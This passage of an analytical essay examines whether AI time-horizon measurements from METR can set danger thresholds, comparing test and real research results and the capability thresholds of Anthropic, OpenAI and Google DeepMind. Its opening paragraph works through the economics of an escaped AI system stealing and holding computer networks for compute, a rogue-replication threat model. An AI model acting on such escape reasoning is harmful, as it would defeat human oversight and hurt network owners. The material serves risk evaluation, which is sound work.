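An escaped system would also have to keep control of the computers it took. If its chance of discovery were the same every day and its median dwell time were 14 days, it would keep each network for about 20 days on average. At $8,400 per break-in, that is about $416 a day, slightly less than the $480 a day it would pay to rent eight chips. Many networks don't have eight suitable chips, and running a large AI model on stolen ones might attract attention sooner. If the system stayed hidden for 122 days on average, the cost would fall to $69 a day, making stolen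 computing power much cheaper than rented, even if the system were no better at breaking in. An evaluator would need a months-long test, with people looking for the intruder, to find out whether a system could stay hidden that long, however few hours of expert work the operation required.

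## Whether an hour on a test suite equals an hour of real work

Cyber ranges and METR's task suite are artificial, so to turn a test result into a danger level, an evaluator has to assume that a system with a time horizon of D hours on test tasks can do a real activity that takes people D hours. Two results from November 2026 make this assumption hard to believe, at least for AI research.

According to Faisal's summary of METR's update, recent models can finish test tasks that take a person about a work week. In the same week as the update, OpenAI reported how often AI agents had finished, without human help, real tasks from its researchers. The success rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column uses the illustrative success curve with a slope of 0.8.

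| Human time for the task | Agents' success, March | Agents' success, October | Prediction for a 40-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 89% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 83% |

On the same curve, OpenAI's October figures correspond to a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours (from the first row) or 2.6 hours (from the second). METR's figure is about 16 times as long. If that ratio held for longer work, a system would need a test horizon of about 2,700 hours to have an even chance of finishing a real month-long project.

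### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an earlier round of these measurements. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

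The human times are estimates and may not be comparable with METR's. If they describe an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code, a newcomer like METR's contractors would need longer. If a newcomer took twice as long, the agents' horizon would be about five hours in METR's terms, and the gap would shrink to a factor of about eight. Leaving out uncertain outcomes, however, probably makes the horizon look longer than it is, because AI tends to do badly at work that is hard to judge, as METR's judgement tasks showed.

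OpenAI's definition of success also matters. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some help were finishing over 70% of these tasks, twice the unaided figure. Researchers may sometimes have intervened because they had changed their minds or forgotten to mention something that METR would have put in the instructions, rather than because the agent was stuck.

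This helps explain how OpenAI could also say in September that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the illustrative curve, an agent with a 2.5-hour horizon would finish only about 14% of 24-hour tasks without human help, but OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

Agents that usually fail when working alone can still be very useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports on an OpenAI survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to treat a short time horizon on real work as proof that AI isn't speeding up research.

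### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to give to agents, so the tasks are not a random sample of their work. If a researcher expects an agent to fail and does the task themselves, the failure never enters the data. The 46% is therefore probably higher than agents would achieve on all research tasks of two to four hours. But some researchers may try agents on nearly hopeless tasks, since a failed attempt takes little of their time.

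These choices also make it hard to interpret the rise from 23% to 46%. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned researchers may have changed what they delegated. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring went from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

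Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale. OpenAI found that agent use had grown notably since January in monitoring and other categories. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

If the two kinds of task were about the same length, the difference between 79% and 25% would correspond to a 20-fold difference in horizon on the illustrative curve. The kind of research task would then matter at least as much as whether the task came from METR's suite or OpenAI's real work.

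### Naam's ratios

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared test horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that, at 80% success, the test horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. The Google data come from what the company published about its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam estimated the test horizons in this comparison from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than using horizons METR had measured for these models. Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

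METR's November result, a 50% horizon of 40 hours, allows a rough check of these ratios. On the illustrative curve, it corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours, which is 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 46 times Google's nine minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore reasonable, given the internal figures. The ratios of 133 and 177 deserve much less weight because they rest on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies a 50% horizon of about 150 hours, nearly four times what METR reported.

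The internal figures are less reliable. Extrapolating from OpenAI's two October success rates to shorter tasks gives an 80% horizon of 16 to 28 minutes, depending on the slope, which would put OpenAI's ratio between 15 and 26.

The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could finish. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, perhaps because the idea was wrong or the data didn't exist. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On the illustrative curve, this makes the 80% horizon nearly six times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.6 times shorter. METR describes an extreme case in which faults in a test suite limit every model to 98%, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. Naam responds to the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum.

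Differences between tasks of the same length are another problem. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which accounting for these differences changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

Naam's comparison is decent evidence that the gap between tests and real research is large, though poor evidence of how large. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible and newcomers would take twice as long as its staff, the gap at 50% success would be about six times. A gap of anywhere from six to 35 times seems compatible with OpenAI's data. In March, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. That estimate now looks too optimistic.

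Naam used little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its AI development work by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind this estimate came from Claude itself. The estimate is a share of work rather than a success rate, so nobody can convert it into a horizon.

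### Why test tasks are easier

METR's tasks have clear goals, and a program usually checks whether the agent has met them. An agent asked to make a script run faster can time the script after every change and keep whatever helps. A researcher who wants to know why a new model handles long documents badly has no such measure of progress, and may have to see several bad answers before they can recognise a good one.

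The test tasks also come with all the information an agent needs. Real work often depends on things nobody has written down, such as which results colleagues distrust or why the team abandoned an earlier design. A human contractor would struggle with this too, so some of the gap between AI and a team's own staff comes from being new to the project.

Real work is also messier than a test. The goal may change halfway through, other people may edit the same files, and a mistake may use up computing power the team can't recover. METR can restart a failed test, so its agents rarely have to deal with the consequences of an earlier error.

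Training probably makes agents better at test tasks than at other work. AI companies train models on huge numbers of problems that a program can grade, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. METR points out that anyone who can grade a task automatically can also use it for training. Even if a company never sees METR's tasks, it can train on similar ones. To avoid any overestimate of real-world ability, METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the companies' own, which is hard.

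The choice of tasks could add to the bias. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. It is less likely to include work on which nobody expects quick progress, so horizons may also grow faster on the suite than elsewhere.

These causes affect some dangerous activities much more than others. Taking over a computer network is a clear goal, success is easy to check, and companies can train models on simulated networks, so the 16-fold gap in OpenAI's research work is no reason to dismiss a 20-hour horizon in cybersecurity. A large gap seems much more likely in running a business, where goals are unclear and customers are unpredictable.

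### Horizons in other fields

METR has tried its method outside software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but METR reported in 2025 that horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent works by looking at a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. That ratio may have changed, but if it still held, a system with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour when using a screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

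An evaluator who compares a time horizon measured on software tasks with the time people take to start an online shop ignores this difference. An agent can avoid using the screen when a website offers a programming interface, but it may well need the screen to open accounts and check how a shop looks.

Human time sometimes doesn't predict AI success. OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software tasks. The METR author who reports this thinks price should be a decent proxy for hours of engineering work, and doesn't know why there was no correlation. Perhaps clients pay more for urgent jobs, or for jobs that few freelancers want. Whatever the reason, what a company paid for a project seems to be a poor guide to how hard an AI would find it.

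Nguyen and Fithian mention two similar results. METR found that the time video-understanding tasks take humans correlated so weakly with AI success that it doubted whether the time horizon was a sound measure for those tasks. In 2026, Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that human time was also a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

If longer tasks in a field aren't reliably harder for AI, no value of D can separate the tasks a system can do from those it can't. This is a worse problem for a duration threshold than a constant 16-fold gap, which an evaluator could correct for by multiplying D by 16.

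### When more human time adds little difficulty

Even in software, an extra hour of human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian studied this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficult each task was from which systems could do it, and then looked at how difficulty rose with human time. Their simpler model has the form

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

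where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $\alpha$ is the system's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's fitted curve is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian allowed $f$ to be nonlinear and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement in prediction came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

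The internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes in Naam's comparison both fall in this range. If real research work has a similar flat stretch, a small change in success rates could make those horizons several times longer or shorter.

A flat stretch among longer tasks would matter more for danger thresholds. Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the nearly straight relationship must continue beyond that. If $f$ were flat between 40 and 400 hours, a minor improvement could take a system from a one-week horizon to a ten-week one, past a one-month threshold. The developer would have almost no warning, but the system would be only slightly more capable than before. If $f$ were steep there instead, a system could improve a great deal without reaching the threshold.

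Nguyen and Fithian also list questions to ask about a measure like this, including whether its tasks represent real ones. They assume the tasks do and examine only how well human time predicts difficulty within METR's suite, so their results are not evidence against the gap between METR's suite and OpenAI's real work.

### How the risk of failure changes during a task

A success curve compares results on different tasks of different lengths, so it does not show how a system's chance of success changes as a single task gets longer. Evaluators need that information when a system can do part of a harmful project and might be able to finish the rest.

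Suppose a system has a 50% chance of finishing a particular 40-hour project, and someone extends the project to 160 hours with more work of the same kind. In Zhao's model, the chance of success after $t$ hours is

$$p(t) = 0.5^{(t/40)^k}$$

where $k$ describes how the risk of failure changes as the work goes on. The risk falls if $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Falling risk might mean that an agent learns its way around the project, and rising risk that small errors build up.

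| Risk of failure during the task | Chance of finishing the 160-hour version | Chance that two runs of a 40-hour task both succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls ($k$ = 0.8) | 12% | 33% |
| Constant ($k$ = 1) | 6% | 36% |
| Rises ($k$ = 2) | 1 in 65,000 | 43% |

The middle column describes this one project, while the last is an average over many 40-hour tasks. Zhao proves that all three patterns can produce exactly the same success curve, with 50% success at 40 hours and 25% at 160, if each has a different mix of easy and hard tasks. An evaluator therefore couldn't determine which row was right from the curve alone, even if it were measured perfectly.

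Repeated runs of the same task can help, as the last column shows. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. On METR's first set of tasks, the results for the five leading models are evidence against both a falling and a constant risk. On the larger second set, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human times.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions that the data can't verify. Zhao also can't tell whether the risk rises during a task or whether human time is just a loose measure of difficulty. Settling that would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths. Until someone does them, success at week-long tasks is weak evidence that a system could sustain a month-long operation.

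### Whether rankings and trends survive

In METR's list of clarifications, one of the original paper's main authors defends time horizons by arguing that their growth rate matters more than their exact level. If real-work horizons are always 16 times shorter but grow at the same pace, they will reach any given level four doublings later, a delay of only about 14 months at the current rate.

OpenAI's data give this defence some support. On the illustrative curve, the agents' horizon on real tasks rose from about 35 minutes in March to about two and a half hours in October, so it doubled every 3.0 to 3.7 months, compared with METR's figure of 3.6 months for its test tasks. The gap between the horizons on the two kinds of task also seems to have stayed about the same. In February, METR's noisy estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, about 20 times OpenAI's figure for March.

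But changes in what researchers delegated could account for some of that growth. If October's mix of tasks would have raised the March success rate from 23% to 30%, the doubling time would be between five and six months. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. Neither result is conclusive, because Naam's comparison covers a shorter period and uses the more fragile 80% figures, and the other estimate relies on success rates from only two months.

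Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI capability has no good scale, because no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. A higher score usually means a better system, but the size of the difference may mean very little. If I score six out of ten on a maths test and you score four, I am probably better at maths, but not 50% better.

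Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from one to the other would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. ECI scores rise in a fairly straight line over time. Lewis considers the charts of time horizons and ECI scores essentially the same picture on different scales. Both show progress speeding up at the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation, since people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day.

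Lewis's argument is less of a problem for a danger threshold than it first seems. A threshold only has to separate systems that can do something harmful from those that can't, and a reliable ranking is enough for that if someone knows where to draw the line. But the argument does undermine any claim about how far a model is from the threshold. A developer whose model is at a quarter of the threshold can't conclude that it is far from dangerous.

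Evaluators can't set a threshold from human timings alone, because the relationship between test hours and real hours differs so much between activities. They could instead give models of different strengths the harmful activity itself, or a close and safe imitation, and record the test horizon at which models start to succeed. AISI's ranges come fairly close to this for cyber operations. For AI research, a developer could compare each new model's test horizon with its success on the company's own work, as long as researchers assigned some of the tasks at random instead of choosing which ones to delegate.

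## Replacing a human role or completing a task of fixed length

Even if a company assigned tasks to its AI agents at random, the results would not measure whether the agents can think of the tasks themselves, which is part of a researcher's job. Partly for this reason, some AI companies use a role threshold, which treats an AI as dangerous once it can replace a kind of worker, such as an entry-level researcher.

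A task has instructions and an end, so an evaluator can time it and score the result. A role is an open-ended series of tasks in which the worker also has to choose what to do next, remember what happened months ago, deal with colleagues and correct their own mistakes. For example, making a training script run 20% faster is a task, but the engineer whose role is to manage training speed might decide to leave the script alone because a colleague is about to replace it.

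Mistakes also matter differently in a role. A failed test task lowers a score, but a fault in a company's code stays there until someone repairs it. Suppose each job leaves behind $r$ jobs' worth of repairs on average, and the repairs are just as likely to contain faults. If $r$ is below 1, the total work for each original job is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If 20% of a system's jobs contain a fault, and each fault takes two jobs' worth of work to find and fix, $r$ is 0.4 and each job takes about 1.7 jobs' worth of work in total. If 50% contain a fault, $r$ is 1 and the repairs never end. Only the first system could hold the job, even though their benchmark scores of 80% and 50% would look only moderately different.

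### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic's models can meet in two ways. The first is being able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is the doubling of overall progress discussed earlier.

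The cost limit is probably not what makes this threshold hard to meet. If a researcher costs a company $4,000 a day (about $1 million a year), the limit would be $20,000 a day. At OpenAI, one in ten researchers already uses more than $7,000 of AI a day at customer prices, and the company still needs its researchers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. Signs include a superhuman research-scientist agent, or OpenAI producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's policy is not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also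 requires safeguards during development.

These definitions may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company still used the same two levels in November. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that, according to *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026).

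Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers machine learning research and misalignment in one section, probably because an AI that does a company's research would have many chances to sabotage it. The framework has one critical level for automating this research and another for accelerating it. In earlier versions, an AI reached the automation level if it could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The April update also added "tracked" levels in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached neither research level, and gives a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027.

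| Threshold | Role to replace | Outcome to observe | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The entire research staff | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Disputed |
| OpenAI, High | An engineer who assists each researcher | None | GPT-6.2 Astra has reached it |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A model generation in a fifth of the time | Not reached |
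| Google DeepMind | A research team, in earlier versions | AI research accelerates | Gemini 4 Argon has not reached it |

These roles need very different amounts of judgement. An assistant can be very useful without choosing projects, but an entire research staff has to make every choice. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's High level years before Anthropic's staff-replacement mark, although both thresholds describe AI doing AI research.

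### How Anthropic moved away from hours

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, and its evaluations for autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint because it no longer thought abilities at that level needed stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress.

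Whether models could fill an entry-level role became hard to judge as they approached that level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's risk report that month cited a survey about how staff used its models, but METR concluded in May that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

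Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress.

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, as much as in three ordinary years. If research speeds up with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 21% faster.

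In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity by deciding that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress, because the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. For example, if good ideas became harder to find and progress would halve without AI, AI that doubled it would only restore the earlier pace. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the newer wording harder to parse but fine.

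Anthropic has defined its threshold first by task length in hours, then by the role of a junior researcher, and now by an outcome. It dropped the hours because they set the bar too low, and the junior role after finding it too subjective to rule out. Dropping the role also removed an earlier warning than either of the current tests would give. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

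### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

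The name describes a role, but the definition is mostly about tasks and their length. A human intern might spend 12 weeks, or 480 hours, on a single project. If "a few days" means three, the definition requires only 24 hours of connected work, a twentieth as much. A human intern would also be expected to use in week ten what they learned in week two, which the definition doesn't require. The definition also doesn't include a success rate, so it is unclear how often a system must finish a three-day task to qualify.

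OpenAI probably resorted to a duration because it needed something it could measure, but this also let it choose a convenient part of the role. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

Much of the published evidence concerned how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures the work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers agents could replace. An agent can do a day's human work in an hour, or run all day and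 produce nothing useful.

The kind of work agents do is more informative. OpenAI used a classification by Epoch AI to sort the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text agents produced. That share is weak evidence on its own, because cancelling a project takes far less text than programming one. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Those decisions are most of what distinguishes a research role from a set of research tasks.

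The automated AI researcher is a much more open-ended goal. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), but gives no task length. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from later in September, also aims to find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop, so even this system might share the job with people. OpenAI also treats the goal as risky. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

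If OpenAI eventually defines the researcher by task length as well, the goal would look achievable. At METR's latest pace, task length would double five times in the 18 months between the two deadlines, from 24 hours to 768, or about four and a half months of full-time work. Many small research projects take less than that. But a system could complete a five-month project that someone else had defined and still be unable to choose one worth doing.

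Long tasks require many choices. Someone who asks for "a better way to train this model" and waits five months has delegated hundreds of decisions about what to try. The difference between a task and a role therefore shrinks as tasks get longer and their instructions get vaguer, which makes very long time horizons hard to interpret.

### The three-year puzzle

METR left open whether an AI with a three-year horizon would get feedback from a manager during a three-year project or do it alone.

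The argument for including the manager is that people don't work for three years without feedback. If the people METR timed had a weekly meeting, the agent should have one too. Otherwise, the test would compare an isolated AI with a supported human. Many people would also fail without feedback, perhaps by spending a year on something nobody wanted.

On the other hand, extrapolating METR's trend to three years means extrapolating performance on self-contained tasks done without a manager. If an AI replaces a worker but a manager keeps catching its mistakes, it hasn't replaced the manager.

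The two readings can require very different levels of reliability. Three working years are about 150 weeks, or 6,000 hours. Suppose the risk of a mistake that ruins the project is the same every week. To have an even chance of finishing alone, the AI can make such a mistake in only about 0.46% of weeks. If a manager catches nine out of ten of these mistakes in time, the AI can make one in about 4.6% of weeks. Without the manager, the same AI would have a 50% horizon of only about 15 weeks, or 600 hours, instead of three years.

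For AI research automation, including the manager makes more sense, because AI companies have people available to give feedback. A weekly one-hour meeting would take 150 hours over the project, or 2.5% of the worker's 6,000 hours. By the limit METR used in 2025, that would still allow a 40-fold speed-up, well above METR's tenfold mark. The manager could run out of time before then. If the AI finishes in a fifth of the time, it will need a meeting every working day, and a manager with eight such projects would spend nearly the whole day in meetings.

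An AI engaged in rogue replication would have no manager, so the independent reading applies unless a sponsor or other copies of the AI could supply the feedback a manager would give.

Evaluators could measure both horizons by running each long task twice, once without human contact and once with a fixed amount of feedback, such as one hour for every 40 hours of human work. METR's suite has no such tasks yet, so nobody knows how much the two horizons differ for current systems.

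### Whether a role makes a better threshold

Automating AI research is dangerous because people are no longer needed to direct and check the work, and a role threshold describes that situation fairly directly. It includes planning and interpretation, which take little time and so get too little weight in a threshold measured in hours. It also avoids the question of whose hours to count.

But nobody has a good test for replacing a role. Suppose a company puts an AI in place of one engineer on each of ten teams for 12 weeks, and five teams say they would keep it. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 81%. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow by about 70% during the trial, so the tested AI would be well behind the newest one by the end. Running the AI faster wouldn't shorten the trial much, because its human colleagues would still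 work at their usual speed.

Role names are also vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to "superhuman research-scientist" on these grounds, since AI is already superhuman at some narrow parts of research and OpenAI gives no criterion for when that is enough. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

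A company that judges its own model has a reason to overrate it, because declaring an automated intern is good publicity, and a reason to underrate it, because declaring a dangerous capability brings extra safeguards and delays. OpenAI did rate GPT-6.2 Astra as High, so it doesn't always choose the convenient answer. Still, outsiders would find it hard to show that a company was wrong to rate a model as just short of filling a role.

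Durations have an advantage here, because an outside evaluator can run the same tasks and get a different answer. A test of fixed tasks also takes days instead of months. However, this advantage lasts only while the tasks are hard enough. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too well to be told apart. Anthropic therefore still had to rely on judgement. SiliconANGLE reports that it judged the doubling threshold not yet met, but was "less confident" than before.

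Replacing a human role therefore better describes what a company should worry about, while a set of timed tasks is better for detecting when AI may be close to doing so. Neither passing nor failing the tasks proves whether an AI can replace someone in the role.

### Outcome thresholds

A third option is to define the danger level by an effect, regardless of which tasks or roles produce it. Examples are Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress and the tenfold speed-up, which METR defines by comparison with researchers without AI assistance.

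METR's mark compares researchers' speed with what it would be without AI, while Anthropic's threshold compares progress with its earlier pace. In the example where AI only offsets a slowdown, researchers could be ten times faster than they would be without AI, enough to meet METR's mark, even though progress is too slow to meet Anthropic's threshold because it is no faster than before. Anthropic's threshold could also miss a company whose researchers had become largely unnecessary if a chip shortage held progress back, but Anthropic's staff-replacement test covers that case.

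Replacing a human role doesn't determine the outcome either. In a statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, leaders of several AI companies say that their companies could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

Evaluators can't easily convert a time horizon into a speed-up. METR explains that they would need to know how long a person spends writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand when an AI with a given horizon helps with a task of a given length. Suppose a ten-hour job needs four interventions of 15 minutes each. If the horizon doubles and the number of interventions halves, but each now takes 25 minutes because the failures are more complicated, the person saves only ten minutes. METR warns that doubling the horizon therefore doesn't double the degree of automation.

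### Current estimates of the speed-up

The available estimates measure different things, so a reader could use them to support almost any conclusion:

| What became faster | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic staff's own work | About 12 times | Informal self-reports |
| Optimising one fine-tuning script | 1.8 times | Randomised pilot comparing a newer AI model with an older one |
| Anthropic's research, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than twice | The company's judgement |
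| Anthropic's overall progress since October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR's assessment of company data |

The August estimate comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which also reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. Writing most of the code evidently doesn't make research several times faster, because other work remains. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

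Only the 12-fold figure exceeds METR's tenfold mark, and it is the least reliable. People may be judging by how long their current output would have taken by hand, even though they would have skipped much of that work without AI. For example, an engineer who uses AI to make ten charts instead of one may not learn ten times as much.

METR's estimate of overall progress gives another way to check whether Anthropic reached the tenfold mark. If AI caused the whole acceleration, and research and computing power had contributed equally before it, Cotra's method implies that researchers became nine times as productive. But the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and three times, correspond to researchers becoming about 2.6 and 25 times as productive. The public evidence therefore can't settle whether Anthropic was well short of the tenfold mark or far past it.

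Outcome thresholds also give late warnings. If an evaluator needs six months of results to be confident that progress has doubled, the company will by then have made what used to be a year's worth of progress. Anthropic partly addresses this by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones, but deciding whether to expect a doubling again takes judgement.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) propose that companies track more immediate signs of automation, including how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to computing instead of people, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems have permission to do. Records of researchers' time would supply much of the data METR needs to convert horizons into speed-ups. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly.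 For example, they would be concerned if AI was making more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

Some of these measures could also make a role threshold easier to check. A company could track the share of its experiments that an AI chose without a person's approval, and agree in advance to an outside review once that share passed 10%. Approval should count only if the researcher evaluated the proposed experiment, since a researcher who accepts every suggestion has already handed that part of the job to the AI. The company could start tracking this immediately, long before anyone could show that its progress had doubled.

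## How far a threshold moves when the estimates change

A company that sets a danger threshold in hours needs to know roughly how wrong that number could be. Suppose two of its researchers finished a machine learning project in 500 hours of combined work. The company wants the threshold to mark the point where an AI system has an even chance of finishing that project alone, so it starts with a time horizon of 500 hours.

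Some errors in this figure have a known direction, so the company can correct for them. Others could make the figure too high or too low, so the threshold becomes a range.

### Corrections with a known direction

The two researchers knew the company's code and were probably more skilled than the newcomers METR hired to set its task lengths. If those newcomers would need twice as long, the project is 1,000 hours long on METR's scale.

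AI agents also do worse on real work than on tests, by a factor of about 16 going by OpenAI's success rates. That factor probably already includes the difference in familiarity, so taking out the two leaves a gap of eight:

$$500 \times 2 \times 8 = 8{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

The threshold doesn't depend much on the exact familiarity factor. If the factor were five, the low end of what Kwa and colleagues found for small fixes, the remaining gap would be 3.2 and the product would still be 16. But this holds only if newcomers lose the same proportion of time on a 500-hour project as on OpenAI's tasks of two to eight hours. They probably lose a smaller proportion, since they have to learn the code only once. If they took 1.5 times as long on the full project as people who already knew the code, the threshold would be 6,000 hours.

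The success rate also moves the threshold, but the company chooses it. On the illustrative success curve with a slope of 0.8, requiring 80% success instead of 50% multiplies the threshold by 5.7, to about 45,000 hours. If the company thinks a 20% chance of success is already dangerous, it should instead divide the 50% threshold by 5.7, which gives about 1,400 hours. Requiring repeated success matters less. In an analysis Zhao cites, the task length with a 50% chance that all four runs succeed was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

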